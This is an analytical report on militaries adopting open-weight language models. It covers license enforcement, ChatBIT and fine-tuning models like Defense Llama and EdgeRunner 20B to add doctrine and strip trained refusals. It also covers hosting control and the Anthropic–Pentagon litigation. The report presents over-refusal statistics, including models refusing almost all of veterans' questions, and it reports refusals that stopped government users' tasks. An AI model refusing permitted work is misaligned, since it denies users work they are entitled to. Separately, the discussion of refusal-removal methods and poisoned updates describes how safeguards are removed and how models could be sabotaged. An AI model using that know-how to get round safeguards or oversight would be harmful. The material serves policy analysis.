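According to the Federal Circuit's *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States* (2025), the Navy bought 100 licenses for BS Contact Geo in 2008, each for one installation on one computer. In 2012 the two sides switched to a floating license, which let the Navy install the program on any number of computers as long as no more than 20 people used it at once. The Navy agreed to enforce that limit with a tracking program called Flexera. The next year it began installing BS Contact Geo across the organization, eventually on more than 429,000 computers. It had paid for 119 copies in all, according to Crowell & Moring's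 *Stopped in its Tracks* (2021). Flexera did not work as intended and never limited the number of simultaneous users.

Bitmanagement sued in July 2016. The Court of Federal Claims first ruled for the Navy, finding that the company had implicitly permitted the copies. In 2021 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for such cases, agreed about the permission but held that it depended on the Navy using Flexera. The Navy had broken that condition, so its copying was infringement.

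Bitmanagement then asked for $200 for each of 429,567 copies, or $85,913,400. The court awarded $154,400, plus compensation for the delay.

The difference comes from how the court calculated the award. The court imagined the license that the two sides would have negotiated in 2013, when the infringement began, and concluded that they would have priced it mainly by use. It found that the Navy would have needed licenses for 597 more individual users at $200 each ($119,400) and another 100 floating licenses at $350 each ($35,000). The award equals about 36 cents for each copy the Navy made. The Federal Circuit upheld it in January 2025, eight and a half years after Bitmanagement sued.

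The Navy produced logs of its use for only two of the three years in question, and only for use with its own platform. For the missing year, the court used the higher of the two known figures, 224 users. Bitmanagement had to rely on the Navy's records because it could not see inside the Navy's network any better than Meta could.

A developer of a free model would start from a worse position than Bitmanagement, which had a price list. Meta has charged nothing for Llama licenses, including to defense contractors, so an imagined negotiation might well end close to zero too. Section 1498(b) does guarantee the minimum damages set by the copyright statute, which the Federal Circuit gives as $750, but that amount would probably not lead an agency to stop using a useful model.

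The sum may not be typical. Bitmanagement based its claim entirely on the number of copies and offered no alternative calculation, and the trial judge hinted at a larger award if the judge had felt free to count copies. The company was also in poor financial shape in 2013, which weakened its position in the imagined negotiation. Another appeals court had made an infringer pay even for copies it never used, but the Federal Circuit distinguished that case because the license there expressly charged for each copy. A developer might therefore do better if its license set a price for the uses it wanted to discourage. But this would only raise the cost of military use, and a defense ministry can afford to pay a lot. The Federal Circuit has described the government's position in such cases as "essentially a compulsory, non-exclusive license."

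### When the government breaks a lock

In an earlier case, the software did have a built-in expiration date. An Air Force employee named Davenport had written the program, and a company called Blueport later claimed the rights to it. The government hired another firm, which altered the program's object code to bypass the expiration date, according to Loeb & Loeb (2008).

Blueport sued over both the copying and the circumvention of the program's technical protection, but lost on both claims. It brought the second claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids people to circumvent technical protections on copyrighted works. Filewrapper's *Federal Circuit addresses scope of immunity waiver for copyright and DMCA claims* (2008) explains that the copyright claim failed because Davenport's job had put him in a position to influence the government's use of the program, a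 situation that section 1498(b) excludes. That exclusion would not affect Meta or Google, but the DMCA ruling would. The court held that the government had not consented to suits under the DMCA at all, so if an agency removed an expiration date that a developer had put on a model, the developer could not use the DMCA against the agency.

### ChatBIT and foreign governments

Section 1498 protects only the United States. For foreign governments, the clearest test of a license is ChatBIT, an intelligence tool that researchers with ties to China's military built on Llama.

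*Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes how six researchers fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on about 100,000 dialogue records on military subjects that they had collected from the internet. The researchers wanted the model to answer questions about public military information with fewer fabrications. Two of them worked at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body, and the others were at the Beijing Institute of Technology and Minzu University.

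In the researchers' tests, ChatBIT scored between 1.6 and 3.2 points higher than Vicuna-13B, a chatbot that other researchers had built on Llama. The tests used four standard measures of how closely the words and phrases in an answer match those in a reference answer. This is a modest result on a narrow test, and it is little evidence that an intelligence officer could trust the answers. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called the 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" next to the trillions of tokens, or fragments of text, used to train most models. That comparison is a little unfair, since fine-tuning normally needs far less data than training from scratch.

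Accounts differ on which version of Llama the researchers used. The Reuters report *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) identified it as Llama 2 13B and dated its release to February 2023, but Meta released the first Llama that month and Llama 2 in July. The researchers' own abstract names LLaMA-13B, which suggests they used the first version.

Meta's legal position depends partly on which version of Llama the Chinese researchers used. Meta released the first Llama for research and noncommercial use, and its weights soon spread online without permission. In March 2023 Meta sent takedown requests to sites hosting unofficial copies, but according to Henderson and Lemley it gave up as the copies multiplied and people began to contest the requests. It isn't clear where the Chinese researchers got their copy. If it was unofficial, they may never have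 agreed to any terms, and Meta would have to rely on a copyright in the weights that it may not have.

ChatBIT became known because its researchers described it in a Chinese defense journal. No one has reported that Meta discovered it through its own monitoring. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024), an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, traced ChatBIT and several similar projects through published papers, a method that would miss unpublished work. Researchers at the state aircraft maker AVIC had used Llama 2 to help plan the jamming of enemy radar, and their system scored roughly 25 to 31 percent better in simulation. Others at the arms maker NORINCO had worked on using the model in simulated forces for military training.

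Besides publicly calling the use unauthorized, Meta could have sent a termination notice, but the researchers would have had little reason to obey it.

A lawsuit doesn't look promising either. Foreign states are generally immune from suit in American courts, with an exception for commercial activity. Meta could argue that taking a software license is commercial, since private companies routinely do it, but it would also have to show a sufficient connection to the United States. Even if Meta won, American law would still protect the foreign government's military property from seizure. Meta would face the same obstacles if it sued an allied defense ministry. It could instead sue in China, but a Chinese court seems unlikely to stop a Chinese military academy from using a model that anyone could download.

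Cheung called Meta's restrictions "paper tigers." They did let Meta say publicly that it had not approved the Chinese military's use of its models, which had some value while members of Congress were asking about export controls. But they don't appear to have discouraged the military much. In *Artificial Eyes*, a report from the security company Recorded Future, Haver (2025) judged it very likely that the military and its suppliers had built intelligence tools on generative models, including foreign ones. Some of those models were proprietary, so withholding the weights had not prevented military use either.

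## How open models are retrained for defense work

A license may do little to stop an army that has a model's weights, but the model's trained refusals can still limit its military use. An ordinary chatbot may well refuse to tell an officer which bomb to use on a bunker. Agencies and integrators therefore retrain open models, usually to add military knowledge and often to reduce refusals. One startup found with an OpenAI model that adding knowledge does not necessarily reduce refusals.

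### From general model to defense model

Brandon Stackpole, who manages an Army program for classified communications, describes three stages of retraining in AFCEA's *Building a Specialized GPT*. The model first trains on unclassified military text, which teaches it the vocabulary and how to structure a briefing. It then trains on classified documents inside an air-gapped system. Finally, cleared analysts correct and rank its answers.

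Much of this work is supervised fine-tuning. Each training example pairs a question with a good answer, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to give that answer. Armies have plenty of manuals but few sets of questions and answers, so they and their contractors often use other AI models to write them. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) describes how EdgeRunner AI, a startup founded by veterans, does this. One model summarizes each document, another writes questions and answers about its passages, and a third approves, repairs or discards the results.

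When analysts rank answers, the usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. They mark which answers they prefer, or write better ones, and further training makes the model more likely to produce similar ones. This helps with qualities that are hard to describe in a manual, such as tone.

Customers retrain models with the same two methods that developers normally use to train refusals.

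Many defense systems also search a collection of documents before answering. Stackpole says the systems he describes must find and cite the relevant classified documents, which he considers the basis of an analyst's trust. Searching doesn't change the weights, so an agency can add new documents without retraining the model. The model can still misinterpret the documents it finds.

### The Army's TRACLM models

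The Army published an unusually complete account of this process in October 2024. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain*, by Ruiz and Sell of the Army's Research and Analysis Center, describes three generations of a model called TRACLM. Their office had used a small open model to summarize documents on classified networks during an Army experiment and found that it struggled with military jargon.

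TRACLM's developers downloaded 4,329 unclassified documents from the Army's publications website, including regulations, field manuals and technical bulletins. They trained the first version on this text alone, and it could not reliably follow instructions. For the second, they used a larger model and added about 52,000 general questions and answers. This made it a usable chatbot, but it handled follow-up questions badly. For the third, they used a larger open model to turn the documents into about 500,000 questions and answers, and mixed in another 300,000 on general subjects. Training took 26 hours on four Nvidia A100 chips, or about three days including the time to generate the examples.

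The second TRACLM used Meta's Llama 2, and Ruiz and Sell published their work a month before Meta announced its exception for national security. Meta's ban on military use may not have covered research on answering questions about Army manuals, but if it did, nothing in the weights enforced the ban.

The center built MilBench, a set of multiple-choice tests, to evaluate the models. The third TRACLM model averaged 69.2 percent across five Army tests and two general ones, up from 52.2 for the second and 36.1 for the first. Mixtral, a much larger open model without Army training, averaged 66.0, and Meta's Llama 3 8B averaged 63.1.

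TRACLM's biggest advantage over Mixtral was on a task that asks whether one sentence correctly follows another, where TRACLM scored 85.6 percent and Mixtral scored 57.9. Without that task, Mixtral would have had the higher average. The test most like an officer's exam had 577 questions from West Point and Army officer courses. Llama 3, a newer general model, scored 72.9 percent on it, and the Army's TRACLM scored 69.9. The difference is only about 17 questions and could be due to chance, so the two models did roughly equally well.

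Ruiz and Sell compared TRACLM only with other open models. They wanted to keep their test questions secret so that nobody could train a model on them, which they noted might rule out testing commercial models unless the host kept no logs. They also urged "extreme caution" before building TRACLM into Army systems. Mixing in other people's training data can introduce unintended behavior. TRACLM sometimes confidently claimed to come from OpenAI because nobody had removed such statements from the general training examples.

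### Defense Llama

Scale AI announced Defense Llama on November 4, 2024, the same day Meta announced its exception. Scale had fine-tuned the model from Llama 3. Scale AI's *Defense Llama* (2024) called the work a collaboration with Meta and defense experts. Some military users already had access, so Scale must have done much of the work while the public ban still applied to everyone.

Scale built Defense Llama largely because the models it had been testing would not fully answer some questions about warfare, even on secure networks with trained and approved users. In DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils 'Defense Llama' large language model for national security users*, Dan Tadross, then Scale's head of federal delivery and a Marine Corps reservist, said the tests involved combatant commands and a Marine Corps school for war planners. He said an officer will slam the laptop closed if a model replies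 during an exercise, "You should seek a diplomatic solution."

Tadross thought these refusals made sense for the general public, but he wanted fewer of them and a more formal tone for officers. Scale trained the model on military doctrine, international humanitarian law and policies meant to match the Pentagon's rules for armed conflict and its ethical principles for AI. The company used supervised fine-tuning, then human feedback based on the intelligence community's style guides.

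Defense Llama runs only in controlled government environments, inside Scale's Donovan platform. Tadross confirmed to DefenseScoop that people were using it on classified networks but would not say which networks or units. Scale also offered it for use in command-and-control systems and intelligence analysis tools.

In a demonstration for DefenseScoop, Tadross compared Defense Llama with another company's model. He asked both which munition a planner should choose to destroy a hardened structure while limiting damage to a nearby civilian facility. The other model's response was an apology and a statement that the question was outside its scope. Defense Llama gave a long answer listing factors to consider, including the target's hardness, its distance from civilian facilities and the time available. Tadross then asked what tactics Iran had used against coalition forces. The other model refused,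 while Defense Llama produced several paragraphs about missiles, cyber warfare, terrorist groups and naval forces.

Refusing the second question seems hard to defend, since a reader could find the answer in any decent newspaper archive. Whether to refuse the first is harder to judge. Scale showed that its model would answer, but not that the answer was good.

Later that month, The Intercept (2024) asked outside experts about a similar example on Scale's website. In it, a user asked which guided bombs an F-35B could use to destroy a reinforced concrete building with minimal collateral damage, and Defense Llama recommended three. The experts said the answer was so flawed that it was useless. Trevor Ball, a former Army bomb disposal technician, found technical errors, including a type of 500-pound bomb that the United States doesn't have. Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force targeting officer, said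 that anyone who suggested using a language model like this to choose weapons would "be promptly laughed out of the room," and that no American targeting team was doing so.

The experts also objected to the question, which assumed a particular kind of bomb and described only the building's material. A competent adviser would have asked for more information before recommending anything. N.R. Jenzen-Jones, director of the consultancy Armament Research Services, thought the answer would be more dangerous for a non-specialist, who would be less likely to notice the errors. Jessica Dorsey, a law professor at Utrecht University, argued that consulting the tool this way seemed to bypass military planners' legal duties.

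Scale replied that the example was hypothetical and only meant to show that a customized model can respond to military questions. The company called it "ridiculous" to treat the example as real output from a deployed model, and added a caption saying the example was for demonstration only. This is a reasonable defense of the product, but it gives outsiders no evidence of how well it works. Meta declined to comment.

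The example also shows a problem with treating refusals as the main fault to fix, because both refusing and answering were poor responses to this question. A model trained to refuse less still has to learn when to push back, and that probably takes different training examples from the ones that teach it to answer.

By February 2026, Scale was no longer using the name Defense Llama prominently. Its product page, *Fine-Tuned LLMs for Defense*, offered "custom LLMs for defense," still built on Llama 3 and available only in Donovan. Bloomberg Government's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026) reported in May that the Pentagon had raised its September 2025 agreement with Scale from $100 million to $500 million. The agreement covers Donovan and a platform for fine-tuning models on classified networks, according to Pulse 2.0's *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership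 To $500 Million*. The Pentagon seems to be paying for the ability to retrain models rather than for Defense Llama in particular.

Meta is also an investor in Scale, which may well give it more influence over this integrator than its license does.

### EdgeRunner's comparison with GPT-5

EdgeRunner took a smaller model and published more numbers. FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on 1.6 million records that they had produced from military documents and websites. The result, EdgeRunner 20B, can run on a laptop with no network connection. They compared it with GPT-5, then one of the strongest closed models, on four tests of their own:

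- 180 questions on combat arms, mainly infantry work;
- 446 questions for combat medics;
- 142 questions on cyber operations;
- 5,000 questions on general military knowledge.

A former Army cyber expert wrote the cyber test from scratch. AI models helped write the other three tests, and three Army officers checked them. A version of Llama 3.3 retrained for grading then marked the answers.

The company ran each test at three settings for how much the model reasons before answering, making twelve comparisons. EdgeRunner 20B did significantly better in three and GPT-5 in two. In the other seven, the difference was small enough to be chance.

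According to the paper's subtitle, the model has reached "military task parity with GPT-5." That is a bit generous, because a tie on a small test is weak evidence that two models are equally good. At the middle setting, EdgeRunner 20B made 39 percent more errors than GPT-5 on the cyber questions, which still counted as a tie. At the highest setting, it made about 69 percent more errors on the medic questions, which counted as a loss. But on general military knowledge, the largest test, it won at two of the three settings, which is impressive for a model that fits on a laptop.

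The company published only relative error rates and kept the scores and questions private for national security reasons. Readers can therefore tell that one model made more errors than the other, but not whether either was good enough for a medic to rely on.

In August 2026 EdgeRunner and the Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center announced another model, EdgeRunner-Camo. It reduced error rates by up to 37 percent on six new Army tests, according to the company's announcement in Intelligence Community News, *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army AI2C collaborate*. The 37 percent figure is presumably the best of the six results.

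Its training data came partly from CamoGPT, a chatbot the center began prototyping in 2024 that thousands of people reportedly use every day (DefenseScoop, 2026). The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (2026), in *美國陸軍聯手 EdgeRunner AI 軍用 AI 模型錯誤率驟降近四成*, relayed a report that the partners analyzed 1.4 million CamoGPT conversations. They filtered out personal information, questions unrelated to military work and questions that needed outside tools. The Army held these logs itself and used them to make the next model more useful to soldiers.

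### How often models refuse military questions

EdgeRunner 20B had learned a lot about the military but still refused to discuss much of it. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), also at EdgeRunner, tested 31 public models and three of the company's own. Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 questions for the tests without AI help. The company asked for realistic, common questions that a model might treat as unsafe.

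The software first searched each response for typical refusal phrases. If it found one, a grading model classified the response as a refusal, an evasion or an admission of not knowing the answer. The table gives results for some of the models. The remaining responses were mostly evasions or blanks.

| Model | Weights | Answered | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Open | 66.7% | 25.8% |
| EdgeRunner Medium | Built on an open model from Mistral | 63.7% | 33.8% |
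| Llama 4 Scout | Open | 54.3% | 42.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Open | 48.4% | 48.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Closed | 46.6% | 33.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | Closed | 4.2% | 95.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Open | 3.0% | 97.0% |
| EdgeRunner 20B | Built on gpt-oss-20b | 3.0% | 96.7% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | Closed | 1.8% | 98.2% |

EdgeRunner's first round of training, on 1.6 million military records, reduced gpt-oss-20b's refusals by only 0.3 percentage points. Trained refusals generally don't hold up well against further training designed to remove them, but this round was meant to add knowledge.

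The company then altered the model to reduce refusals. Its answer rate rose from 3 percent to 69.5 percent, while its performance on the company's other military tests fell by an average of 2 percent. A version altered further answered 93 percent of the veterans' questions but did 14 percent worse on the military tests, a loss FitzGerald and colleagues considered unacceptable. They concluded that a military model ultimately needs its own complete post-training, without the examples that teach it to refuse such questions.

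The refusals in OpenAI's model were therefore a real obstacle for a customer that wanted nearly all of them gone, but only a small one for a customer willing to accept a model that answered about as often as DeepSeek R1.

These refusal rates are easy to misuse. Defense One's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war* (2026) reported that well-known models reject military commanders' orders about 98 percent of the time, but that was the rate for the worst model, on questions chosen because models might refuse them. On 1,500 variations that other AI models had written, gpt-oss-20b refused 78.5 percent and Llama 4 Scout 25.5 percent. Nobody has published a rate for the ordinary mix of questions that soldiers ask, many of which must be administrative.

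### What the companies' tests can show

Tests like these are most useful for comparing versions of one model. If the questions and the grader stay the same, a large change in the refusal rate after retraining is probably real. EdgeRunner checked its grader against two other AI models, and they agreed at least 98.6 percent of the time, but it had not yet compared the grader with a full set of human judgments. When EdgeRunner used the grader alone, without the search for refusal phrases, the grader sometimes wrongly marked full answers as refusals because of their dangerous content.

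The refusal test does not measure whether an answer is correct or lawful. A response that mentions a made-up bomb still counts as an answer, so Defense Llama's advertised response would presumably have passed.

The knowledge tests do measure correctness, but against official doctrine, which the models also trained on. EdgeRunner removed questions that closely matched its training data, but this kind of test still rewards recall of manuals, and a planner needs more than that. Andrew Markoff, a former Marine who co-founded the military AI company Smack Technologies, said in Defense One's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI* (2026) that the necessary expertise "doesn't exist in doctrinal manuals." Markoff is selling an alternative, but the criticism of Defense Llama's example supports his point.

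Both Scale and EdgeRunner also have a commercial interest in the results. EdgeRunner sells models that refuse less, and it wrote the test that measures how much other models refuse. Scale says it tests its defense models on benchmarks it created. The Intercept noted that the Pentagon's AI office had also chosen Scale to develop ways of testing language models for military planning. The numbers may still be right, but someone without a product to sell should repeat the work.

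In early 2026, three faculty panels at the US Army War College gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok the college's oral examination (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?*, 2026). All four passed without the core course materials. Claude averaged an A and the other three around B+, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The examiners also noticed problems that fixed questions tend to miss. Some answers were too brief, models gave in under pressure, and their performance declined over a long conversation.

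These were general closed models with no special military training, so the result also weakens the case that strategic work needs a specialized model. It provides little evidence about what a medic or an infantry officer needs without a network connection. The developers of the four models can still withdraw them, and an army might reasonably accept a somewhat weaker model to avoid that risk.

### Who checks the replacement

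Customers can use fine-tuning to change which requests a model refuses. But the refusals a developer trains into a model may not match its written usage policy. Llama 4 Scout answered more than half of the veterans' questions even though Meta's policy for Llama 4 bans military use, while gpt-oss-20b refused almost all of them under a far looser policy from OpenAI. An integrator that retrains gpt-oss for lawful military work may therefore be overriding OpenAI's training without breaking any of OpenAI's terms.

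Defenders of retraining argue that developers designed these refusals for the public. A developer that doesn't know who is asking has good reason to be careful about explosives or terrorist tactics. A trained officer on a secure network may need the same information to protect people, and must already follow military law. Novotny, a Cyber Command official, similarly said in Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) that existing military rules cover the risk to hospitals and schools, and that the command checks that its models follow instructions.

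EdgeRunner's researchers want to remove only the behavior that prevents soldiers from carrying out a mission, and to keep many other protections, such as those against harassment or revealing personal information.

Critics question how anyone would know whether this retraining works. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, considers the government's rules for managing AI risk inadequate and expects them to get weaker. It argues that oversight matters throughout a system's development, including during training and refinement. Scale has published no scores for Defense Llama. EdgeRunner lets members of the US military and civil servants ask to audit its tests, but foreign governments and outside researchers don't have that option.

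The defenders are right that many of these refusals protect nobody. Refusing to describe Iran's past tactics does not keep them secret, and a model that turns down 97 percent of veterans' questions is not carefully separating harmful requests from harmless ones. But this shows only that the old policy suited officers poorly. The merit of the new one depends on details such as how a model responds to a request for a strike that would kill too many civilians. Training it on humanitarian law may help, but the results need to be checked.

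Outside researchers have started to write suitable tests. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) turns the law of war, the rules of engagement and the Pentagon's ethics regulation into multiple-choice questions. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) assesses models' military decisions against legal limits on targeting and thresholds for civilian casualties. Anyone can run tests like these on Llama or gpt-oss, much as EdgeRunner measured refusals in 31 public models, but testing Defense Llama requires access to Donovan. The original developer may have no more access to a retrained model than other outsiders, since Apache 2.0 does not require EdgeRunner to show OpenAI what it has changed.

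## Who can switch the system off, and how agencies host open models

A retrained model still needs hardware, so an agency that wants to avoid outside control has to consider hosting as well as licenses and the model's refusals. Small agencies may not be able to afford to host the largest models themselves.

### From download to replacement

An agency typically downloads an open model's weights from the developer or a site such as Hugging Face. Its staff then use a standard program to compute each file's hash, a short code that changes if anybody alters the file, and compare it with the hash the publisher lists. A match shows that the agency has the file the publisher released. It can't reveal a fault that the developer trained into the weights, because the published file has the same fault. The staff also need to check the file format, because some older formats can carry program code that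 runs when a computer loads the model. Safetensors, a newer format, holds little more than the weights.

An agency can move the files onto an air-gapped network on an approved drive or through a data diode, a device that lets data flow in only one direction. Copying the files is quick, but getting permission may take a while.

On the closed network, a serving program loads the weights onto the chips, receives users' requests and divides computing time among them. Free serving programs exist, but they don't always work with a new model at first. In the Interconnects conversation, Lambert said that researchers he works with tried simple experiments on Qwen 3.5, a Chinese open model, and found much of the supporting software broken. He said getting such a model to work takes a few weeks. On an air-gapped network, every fix to that software has to come in by the same route as the weights.

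The agency then connects the model to its documents and databases. Other software has to control which documents the model can search for each user, because an officer cleared for one secret program shouldn't receive answers drawn from another. Access is harder to control if the agency retrains the model on secret documents, because the model may then repeat parts of them to anyone who uses it. The safest rule is to restrict the model to people cleared for everything in its training data.

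When a better model comes out, the agency can repeat these steps and keep the old model running until the new one passes its tests. But fine-tuning doesn't carry over to a different model, so the agency has to redo it. Its training examples and tests may therefore be worth more in the long run than the fine-tuned weights.

### How much hardware a model needs

A model runs quickly only if its weights fit in the memory of the chips that run it. Storing each weight with fewer bits saves memory but usually loses some accuracy. The memory needed, in bytes, is the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight.

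A model with 120 billion parameters at 4 bits each therefore needs 60 gigabytes (GB). By the same formula, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, with 116.8 billion parameters, would take 58.4 GB. It is actually about 65 GB because OpenAI used more than 4 bits for some parameters.

The table applies the formula to several model sizes. It assumes chips with 80 GB of memory, such as Nvidia's H100, with eight chips per server.

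| Parameters | Bits per parameter | Memory for the weights | Chips needed | Servers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 16 | 60 GB | 1 | 1 |
| 120 billion | 4 | 60 GB | 1 | 1 |
| 120 billion | 16 | 240 GB | 3 | 1 |
| 1 trillion | 8 | 1,000 GB | 13 | 2 |
| 2 trillion | 8 | 2,000 GB | 25 | 4 |
| 2 trillion | 16 | 4,000 GB | 50 | 7 |

These are minimums, because a model also needs memory to store intermediate results for each conversation. These results take up more room as conversations get longer and more people use the model. If the weights take up 60 GB of an 80 GB chip, the conversations share the remaining 20 GB. Newer chips have more memory, so an agency would need fewer of them.

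Lambert's guess of eighty servers for a two-trillion-parameter model is twenty times the four needed to hold one copy at 8 bits. A ministry with thousands of users might need many copies running at once, especially for long tasks, so eighty servers might be about right for a large department. A small team with occasional questions could manage with far fewer.

Lambert's $100,000 a day for eighty servers comes to $36.5 million a year, or $1,250 a day per server. At the same rate, the four-server minimum would cost about $1.8 million a year, and a single chip running gpt-oss-120b about $57,000. A small agency could probably afford the single chip, which would cost less than the engineer maintaining it. It would struggle to justify four servers, let alone eighty, especially since chips it owns cost nearly as much when idle.

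A small agency therefore has to use a smaller model, share machines with other agencies, or pay a host to run the model. Paying a host is often the easiest option, but it gives the host custody of the model.

### Four arrangements compared

An agency can always stop using a model. The table shows who else can switch it off, and who can alter or observe it, under four common arrangements. An enclave here means a group of secured machines set apart for government work. A contractor or cloud company may run it.

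| Arrangement | Who can stop the model | Who can alter it | Who can observe its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model on the developer's servers | The developer | The developer | The developer, as far as its contract allows |
| Closed model in a government enclave | The agency or the enclave's operator | The developer can train a new version, but the government decides whether to install it | The agency, and perhaps the operator |
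| Open model run by a cloud company or integrator | The host | The host, or the agency if the host lets it | The host, as far as its contract allows |
| Open model on the agency's own hardware | The agency | The agency | The agency |

Under the first arrangement, the developer has all the controls of an ordinary hosted service, and the agency can only ask for changes. In 2025, for example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix most of this. The agency seems to have been satisfied, but it had to wait for Anthropic to agree that its work was legitimate.

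A cloud company that hosts an open model can cut off a customer, much as Microsoft cut off Unit 8200. The customer is better off than with a closed model because it can run the same weights elsewhere. An American agency may also be able to rely on the General Services Administration's rule that suppliers keep performing during a dispute.

### What the courts heard about Claude on classified networks

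The second arrangement is the hardest to judge from outside, because the weights are secret but the developer doesn't run the machines. The best public evidence comes from Anthropic's lawsuits over the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk.

The Pentagon first argued that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during a war. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with the company, wrote in a March 2, 2026, memo that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" the model or alter its behavior during military operations. In a March 17 court declaration, he called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off the Pentagon's use of Claude before or during an operation.

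In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic denied that it could disable or change Claude once the model is on the Pentagon's classified systems. The company told the federal appeals court in Washington that it has no access to the model there, cannot see how people use it, and can influence it only before deployment.

Judge Rita Lin examined the evidence in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gives the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor and then has no part in running it. That copy does not change. To change it, Anthropic would have to train a new model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies would test before anyone could use it. The testers give the new model prompts that resemble real work and compare its behavior with earlier results and human answers.

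Anthropic also made a separate version of Claude, Claude Gov, for national-security customers. The commercial version has safeguards that monitor for harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a limited monitor that assigns risk scores to prompts, but it can't intervene and Anthropic can't see the scores.

Most of this evidence came from Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business and had an interest in the outcome. But the government did not rebut it, though it could have inspected its own networks for a hidden connection. At a March hearing, the government's lawyer did not dispute that Anthropic had no way to change Claude after deployment, according to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*. Michael's next declaration, a week after the first, no longer mentioned a shutdown. The government later argued that real-time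 access was not the Pentagon's "true concern."

The government's remaining argument was that Anthropic might deliver a new version of Claude that it had deliberately "poisoned" to sabotage military work. Lin wrote that many suppliers of defense software could try to slip something harmful into an update, and that the government had shown no reason to expect it from Anthropic in particular. The worry has some basis, because tests can miss behavior that appears only in rare circumstances. But an open model might also have hidden behavior, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

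Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in August 2026. A month later, the Pentagon won the parallel case, brought under a different law, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

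*Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court noted that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. The court was probably referring to the model's own refusals, not to the remote shutdown that the government had stopped alleging in California. A model can refuse a task without any connection to its developer, so the two courts can both be right about the technology, though they reached opposite results on the law.

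Refusals would also be a problem with an open model. The Pentagon would have had far more refusals from an unaltered copy of gpt-oss-20b than from Claude, but it could have had an integrator retrain gpt-oss-20b without asking OpenAI. With Claude, it had to negotiate with Anthropic or wait for a new version.

Anthropic also had a contract with the Pentagon, and its usage policy banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but the company had no technical means of enforcing the policy. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception. A commander might reasonably object to that requirement. An officer who skipped the call would have broken the contract, but the model would have kept working unless it refused the request itself.

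Anthropic therefore had little more power to stop a deployed copy of Claude than OpenAI has to stop a copy of gpt-oss. Its advantage over OpenAI was that the Pentagon couldn't freely retrain Claude or move it to another host, and needed Anthropic for every new version.

### The Palantir and Nvidia engine

*Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Palantir introduced what it called an intelligent engine for US government agencies on June 30, 2026. Palantir would use it to build custom models from Nemotron, Nvidia's family of open-weight models, and run them on air-gapped networks. Besides the military, the companies were targeting agencies that deal with energy, health care, agriculture, education and transport.

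Nvidia's *Open Models, Closed Environments* says agencies can run the customized models on their own infrastructure, train them on their own data and "retain full ownership of the resulting models," including the weights. It says they can also keep retraining the models as staff use them, without sending the data to an outside provider.

Palantir supplies the software around the model, a package of four existing products that it calls its Sovereign AI Operating System. Foundry brings an agency's data together, and Ontology represents that data as linked objects such as people, vehicles and orders. AIP connects AI models to the data and to tools, and Apollo installs and updates software across different networks. The package also controls which data a model may use, keeps systems isolated from one another and records activity for audits.

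These are commercial products, and Palantir owns them. The agency owns the model, and rents or licenses much of what makes the model useful.

Nvidia's announcement is marketing. It names no agency that was using the engine and gives no test results. The ownership it promises is also slightly weaker than it sounds. Copyright probably doesn't protect weights, so an agency's "ownership" consists mainly of having the file and a promise from its suppliers not to claim it. Having the file is still very useful, because the agency can run it with someone else's software.

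The engine combines two of the four arrangements, and the announcement does not make clear whether agency staff or Palantir's engineers do most of the work of administering the machines. If agency staff do, the engine is close to an open model on agency hardware. If Palantir's engineers do, the agency may own the building and the chips while Palantir controls the model day to day.

### Whether dependence has moved to the integrator

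Nvidia can't switch off a Nemotron model on an air-gapped network. Palantir probably can't switch off its software there remotely either, because neither company has a connection to the network. But Palantir could stop sending updates and withdraw its engineers. Whether the software kept running after a contract ended would depend on the license and on any expiration date Palantir had built in. The government could try to bypass such a date, as it did in the Blueport case.

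The integrator has power mainly because replacing it would be expensive. If an agency wanted to leave after using the engine for three years, it would keep its retrained weights, its original data and any chips it owned. A competent engineer could probably get the model running on a free serving program within days or weeks. But the agency would also have to replace the connections to its databases, the rules about who may see what, and the harness, meaning the programs that give a model its instructions, documents and tools. That could take much longer, and in the meantime the model could answer only from its training.

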